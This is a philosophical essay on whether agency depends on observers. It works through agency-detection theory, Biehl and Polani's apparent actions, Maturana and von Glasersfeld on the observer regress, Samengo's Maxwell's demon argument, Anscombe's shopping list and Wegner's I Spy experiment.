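Psychologists of religion have proposed an evolutionary reason why people see agents so easily. Freire and colleagues trace the idea to Stewart Guthrie and to Justin Barrett, who coined the name "hyperactive agency detection device" for the supposed mechanism. Ignoring a bush that hides a predator can be fatal, while running away from one that only the wind has moved wastes a little energy. Natural selection may therefore favour animals that raise many false alarms.

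Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles in its life, and a predator causes ten of them. Each needless escape costs one unit of energy, and each missed predator does 200 units of harm on average. We can compare three ways of responding, counting only the cost of mistakes:

| When does the animal run? | Missed predators | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when a predator is more likely than not | 6 | 2 | 6 × 200 + 2 = 1,202 |
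| At every rustle | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| At any suspicious rustle | 1 | 150 | 1 × 200 + 150 = 350 |

The animal that runs only when a predator is likely makes just eight mistakes but does worst, while the animal that always runs makes 990 and does better. If p is the probability of a predator, running is worthwhile whenever 200p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1 in 201, about half a per cent.

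The usual objection is that this calculation explains why an animal should run, not why it should believe a predator is there. An animal could correctly estimate the danger at one per cent and run anyway, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. The theory still has to explain why selection would distort the belief as well as the behaviour. Perhaps a crude alarm is faster than an accurate estimate or takes fewer resources to build, but someone would have to show this.

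The result also depends on how much harm a missed predator does. If it did only 20 units, the animal that waits would lose 122 units and the one that always runs would still lose 990. The experiments also suggest that people are more selective than the word "hyperactive" implies. Heider and Simmel's viewers said that the shapes moved the door, never the reverse. Infants who had seen the circle jump for no reason formed no expectation about it, and Johnson and colleagues' infants ignored the furry object when it had no face and didn't respond. None of these people was in danger, so the experiments don't test whether fear of missing a dangerous agent makes people see agents.

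The theory assumes that there is a fact to be wrong about, because a false alarm is an alarm when nothing is there. If being an agent just meant being taken for one, the bush would become an agent as soon as something fled from it, and no alarm could be false. But the theory doesn't refute Maturana. It requires only that no leopard is hiding in the bush, and he can accept that while denying that leopards have purposes.

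### What was wrong with the thunder gods?

Biehl and Polani (2015) begin *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* with people who wrongly attributed storms to gods of thunder and lightning. They then ask what makes a series of observations look like action. By their definition, an observer sees an apparent action when the same observation and the same memory are followed by different things on different occasions, so that she suspects a hidden mechanism.

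Suppose an observer with no memory sees a thrown ball five metres up. It will next be at six metres if it is rising or four if it is falling, but she can't tell which, so the ball seems to act on its own. If she remembers where it was a moment earlier, she can tell whether it is rising or falling, and the apparent action disappears. Similarly, thunder looks like somebody's doing to people who find that similar skies sometimes bring a storm and sometimes don't, and less so to people who can measure the electric charge in a cloud.

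Biehl and Polani also measure apparent goal-directedness, by how much the observations can be compressed. A speck of dust jostled by molecules shows many apparent actions but almost no goal-directedness. A thief who tries one combination after another on a safe shows both, since he never tries the same one twice. These definitions cover only appearances, so the observer without a memory is right that the ball appears to act. She is wrong only if she concludes that it really does act. We need one of the accounts of agency to explain why that conclusion is wrong.

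| Account | Why was it wrong to credit thunder to a god? | Could everyone have been wrong at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Predictions from the god's wishes fail, or add nothing to what people know about the weather. | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No self-maintaining individual produces thunder to meet its own norms. | Yes |
| Rohde and Stewart | Research into the mechanism doesn't support the ascription. | Yes, though only research could reveal it |
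| Anicker and colleagues | It wasn't wrong while people granted the god that standing. Later they withdrew it. | No |
| Maturana | Later observers explain storms differently and treat the earlier account as an illusion. | Only by the standards of some other observer |

The account of agency as a social standing has the most trouble with the thunder god. People can withdraw a standing without having been wrong to grant it, so on this account those who stopped believing in the god only changed their minds about whom to treat as an agent. They didn't discover that he didn't exist. A defender could say that the god did have a standing, and that priests acted for him as Chassenée spoke for the rats of Autun. That may be true of the god's right to a temple or a sacrifice. But the priests didn't make the thunder, and the belief that somebody did was false however many people shared it.

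Maturana treats different descriptions as equally legitimate, but he still has an account of error. On his view, people recognise a mistake as the hooked trout does, when a later experience leads them to reject an earlier one. Someone who prays for the storm to pass and sees it continue may come to reject the thunder god in this way, and so may a scientist who can produce sparks in a laboratory. Maturana can therefore explain how people came to regard the thunder god as an error, but he can't say that they were already wrong before anyone had the later experience, which is what most of us mean when we say that there never was such a god.

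Thunder is a fairly easy case, because the mistake was to believe in somebody who wasn't there. A person who calls a thermostat an agent doesn't believe in any extra being. Dennett can accept her description and Barandiaran and colleagues can reject it without either side being mistaken about how the device works. She can still be wrong by her own standard, for example if the thermostat has jammed and the heating stays off when she opens a window.

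## If agents exist only for observers, what is the observer?

Someone who calls a thermostat an agent is doing something herself. She watches the box on the wall and passes judgement on it, and most of us would say that this makes her an agent too. If nothing is an agent until somebody takes it for one, then somebody must have taken her for one, and the same goes for that second person. The argument has three premises:

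1. Ascribing agency is something an observer does.
2. Whatever does something is an agent.
3. A thing is an agent only because an observer ascribes agency to it.

Together they imply that every observer needs an observer. Since only a finite number of observers have ever existed, the chain must eventually return to someone already in it. Two people who ascribe agency to each other form such a loop, and as with Anna and Ben, the rule is equally consistent with both being agents and with neither being one. The smallest loop is a person who ascribes agency to herself, and the rule doesn't settle whether she is an agent either.

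The third premise is claim (c), that to be an agent is to be taken for one. Rejecting it ends the regress, but so does rejecting either of the other two premises.

### Maturana's observer

Maturana writes that everything said is said by an observer, speaking to another observer "who could be himself". He also says that the observer is a human being, and that whatever is true of living systems is true of the observer. So his theory has to explain observers as well as bacteria.

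It does so in two steps. The first is a nervous system, which lets an animal respond to relations as well as to physical events. Light changes the sensors in a cat's eye, for example, but the cat responds to a bird. Some animals can also respond to their own internal states as if these were separate things. The second step is language. As Maturana describes it, animals that keep interacting change each other until their behaviour is coordinated, and language begins when they draw distinctions about the distinctions they already share. Two people carrying a sofa, for example, coordinate their movements. When one tells the other "you lifted too soon", they are coordinating the way they coordinate. People who can do this can also describe themselves.

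The constructivist Ernst von Glasersfeld needed more than a decade to work out how an observer arises. In *Distinguishing the Observer* (1990), he writes that a person becomes an observer by distinguishing herself as the one who makes the distinctions. He suggests that Descartes should have written "by distinguishing, I create myself as observer" instead of "I think, therefore I am".

Maturana can therefore reject the first premise. When someone ascribes agency, nervous activity goes on inside her, and calling this activity "ascribing" is one more description of it. That stops the regress as long as the living system exists whether or not anyone describes it, as he and Varela said in 1972 that it does. But in 1970 Maturana had written that, strictly speaking, a living system keeps its identity only with respect to an observer, because everything else about it keeps changing. If so, an observer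 needs an observer to remain one thing, and the regress returns as a problem about identity.

Gerhard Roth objected that Maturana cannot explain living systems as products of an observer's distinctions and also explain observers as products of living systems. Von Glasersfeld replies that it makes no sense to demand a beginning from an openly circular theory. He compares Maturana to someone crossing a glacier in fog who discovers that he is walking in his own footsteps. This answers the demand for a starting point, but the comparison assumes a walker who exists whether or not anyone describes him. Von Glasersfeld himself remarks that Maturana explains how a consciousness becomes an observer but not where that consciousness comes from.

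### Samengo's tailors

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) defends something close to the third premise with an argument from physics. A process looks goal-directed when many starting points lead to the same end. A football may start anywhere in the stadium, and a good team still gets it into the goal. The ball's position is then less uncertain, which means its entropy has fallen. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about where the ball started can't have disappeared and must have passed into something the observer isn't tracking.

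Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through only from right to left, so they all end up on the left. If there are ten molecules, it takes ten yes-or-no answers to say which side each one is on at first, and none at the end. An observer who ignores the demon can say that the gas "wants to shrink". But the demon's memory now contains the ten answers. An observer who counts the demon as part of the system finds that the system's entropy has stayed the same, and has no goal to report.

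Samengo concludes that observers make agents by deciding where to draw their boundaries. For example, we count the stuff that grows every spring as part of a plant, but not the dirt it leaves on the ground every autumn. We divide the world this way because it saves effort. Nobody can follow everything in a dog's brain, but we can predict a good deal of what the dog does by assuming it wants to bury the bone. The effort saved has to be worth the errors the assumption causes. If the demon sometimes stopped working, an observer who believed that the gas wanted to shrink would start making bad predictions.

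Even very simple physical systems can meet this requirement. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and gives off its energy as heat, so it would count as goal-directed too. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, seems to be enough.

Samengo's observers, however, search for useful boundaries, learn from examples and need good predictions to survive. She says that observing goal-directed behaviour is "a goal-oriented behavior in itself", which makes the observer an agent, so somebody must have drawn a boundary around the observer too. Samengo conjectures that the observer's own brain does this. It would build a self on the same principles it uses for dogs and cars, but from vastly more variables, most of which no other brain can reach. She mentions Douglas Hofstadter's idea that a mind observing itself forms a strange loop, but isn't sure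 whether this explains the self or merely connects two unsolved problems. She admits that she is "unable to provide a finished picture of agency" at this level.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating a brain's picture of itself as an agent and the process that produces that picture as one thing. The brain may have to compress what it knows about itself to form the picture, but the compression must already be under way before the picture exists. If that process is enough to make something an observer, then observers don't depend on being observed. Otherwise, Samengo still has to explain how the first picture came about.

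### Can a machine do the ascribing?

The regress also stops if something that isn't an agent can ascribe agency. Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian observer only calculates probabilities, and a program could do the same without being an agent. A security camera that draws a box marked "person" around a moving shape does something similar.

Whether this rescues claim (c) depends on whether the label is an ascription before anyone reads it. If it is, a camera can turn things into agents by labelling them, even a coat swinging on its hook in a draught. If it isn't, the regress starts again with the guard who looks at the screen.

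One could go further and say that people's ascriptions of agency are also mere happenings, and that nobody ever does anything. This view is consistent, and it fits the statement that living systems are purposeless. But it means there are no agents at all, which is different from saying that agents exist for observers.

### The realist's conclusion

Realists accept that ascribing agency is an action and that whoever acts is an agent. They conclude that at least one observer is an agent whether or not anyone ascribes agency to it, though we can't tell from this argument which one. Even Cummins, who finds agency "deeply entwined with the nature of the observer", explains our ascriptions by the striving we know from our own lives. His account therefore seems to require that the observer be an agent before ascribing agency to anything.

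Realists still have to explain how a system could start an action itself. If we trace a movement back from the motor neurons to the motor cortex and then to the basal ganglia, there is no obvious place to say that the action began. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* tries to explain this with a model that puts the important boundary inside the system, between two levels. Barandiaran and colleagues instead wanted the system to mark itself off from its surroundings.

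The lower level includes neurons and their connection strengths, which determine what the network's functions do. The upper level contains a list of which functions to combine and in what order. This list sets an equation that the functions should satisfy, for example that two of them give the same result in either order. When the functions don't satisfy the equation, the lower level adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The list changes according to its own rule, and in the model this rule is the "I" that starts an action. A heating timer works in a roughly similar way, changing the thermostat's target on its own schedule while the thermostat reduces the error.

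But a physical system has to store the list somewhere, as the timer stores its schedule in a chip. If we count this store as part of the lower level, we can describe the whole system with one larger set of rules, as we could with the memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity. Whether there is a separate level then seems to depend on how we divide up the system, which is what realists hoped to avoid. The model also doesn't explain how a system would come to have goals that are meaningful to it.

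### Knowing what one is doing

A more direct objection to the third premise is that people know they are acting without observing themselves. Anscombe compared a man who goes shopping with a list to a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list says butter and he picks up margarine. If the detective has written "butter", he should correct his notes. The shopper can't correct the mistake by changing his list, because the mistake is in what he did.

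For Anscombe, a person's knowledge of her own intentional action is like a shopping list, because what she does has to match it. An ascription of agency is more like the notes of a detective following the shopper, which have to match what the shopper does. If Anscombe is right, a person who knows what she is doing hasn't ascribed agency to herself, so there is no loop in which she counts as an agent only because she ascribes agency to herself.

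In *Biological Agency* (2016), the psychologists Adelina Brizio and Maurizio Tirassa extend the first-person view to other animals. They agree with Maturana that behaviour exists only "in the eye of an observer", but they think agency belongs to the organism's own point of view. They define an agent as a conscious organism that lives in a situation and keeps trying to make that situation more to its liking. When a gazelle notices a lion, a river that was a place to drink may become an obstacle for the lion, and the herd may become a place of safety. The river and the herd have these meanings for the gazelle whether or not anyone is observing her.

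Brizio and Tirassa don't count thermostats, computers or mosquitoes as agents. A flying insect prepares to land when the pattern below it expands, and they say it can't tell a falling petal from a newspaper swung to kill it. They infer from such behavior that insects probably aren't conscious of anything, though they admit that nobody knows whether invertebrates are conscious. On their view, then, agency doesn't depend on an observer, but an observer has to judge from behavior which other animals have it. They don't try to prove that subjectivity has causal power, because they doubt that any single argument would convert an opponent.

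### The swan on the screen

If people were often wrong about their own actions, their knowledge of them might look like one more ascription. The psychologist Daniel Wegner drew this conclusion. He argued that we feel we have willed an action when a thought of it comes just beforehand, fits it and has no obvious rival as its cause. We then "ascribe authorship to ourselves", whether or not the thought produced the action.

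Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 on 51 students, in an experiment known as I Spy. Each student sat opposite an assistant posing as another student, and both rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping every half-minute or so. The student then rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones. In four trials, the assistant had secret instructions to force a stop on a particular object, and the student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

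Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52, hardly lower than the 56 they gave to stops they had been free to make. They gave higher ratings when the word came one or five seconds before a forced stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) reports ratings of up to 65 when the word came one second before the stop.

Reimer thinks the students were unsure how much of the board's movement was their own, a simpler question than whether their thoughts had caused the stop. Two people were pushing the same board and responding to each other's pushes, so neither could tell exactly. When the experimenters asked how much a student had intended a stop, she may have estimated how much her hand had contributed. This would explain the low rating for free stops. Sven Walter, whom Reimer cites, points out that a stop the students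 experienced as fully intended should have scored 100. The experiment also produced few usable ratings, between 27 and 40 for each timing, partly because the assistants sometimes couldn't force the stop.

Reimer's explanation alone doesn't account for the timing, because hearing "swan" a second earlier doesn't change how hard a hand pushes. Perhaps the students couldn't judge the push and relied on having just thought of a swan. If so, Wegner is right that people sometimes infer what they have done from what they were thinking, at least when someone else's hand is on the same board, but this doesn't show that they always do. Knoblich and Repp (2009) find his account a bit pessimistic about the mechanisms by which we accurately recognize what we have caused.

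Wegner also described moving the joystick of a machine in a toy shop and believing he was playing a game while the screen was only showing a demonstration. Reimer, following Walter and Timothy O'Connor, replies that Wegner did do something, because he moved the joystick and was wrong only about its effect. Similarly, a student who took credit for a stop she hadn't made was still moving her hand around with the board, and still choosing a number when she rated the stop. These are mistakes about what an action accomplishes, and Anscombe's shopper would make one too if he didn't notice that the shop had put margarine in a butter wrapper.

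The experiment can't support claim (c) either, because it shows an illusion only if the students could be wrong about who made a stop.

### What the regress leaves standing

Claim (a) is only about evidence, so it doesn't start a regress. Claim (c) starts one only if it also applies to observers. Someone could hold that people are agents in their own right, and that bacteria and thermostats are agents only because people treat them that way. She would then have to say what makes people different. Whether she chose consciousness or the ability to plan, we could look for it in other animals, and any animal that had it would be an agent by the same standard.

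The claim that communities grant agency survives in a similarly limited form, as long as the people who do the granting can already act.

Claim (b), that the verdict depends on the observer's choices, avoids the regress because it doesn't require an actual observer to make those choices. Dennett asks only whether the intentional stance would succeed if somebody took it, and the Bayesian odds follow from the starting assumptions even if nobody calculates them. The "observer" in such a theory is a set of assumptions, which doesn't act and so doesn't need an observer of its own.

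Samengo's account can survive in this form too. If we leave the demon out, the entropy of the gas falls, whether or not anyone has ever thought of doing so. But then her statement that "observers produce agents" is too strong, because observers only choose which agents to notice.
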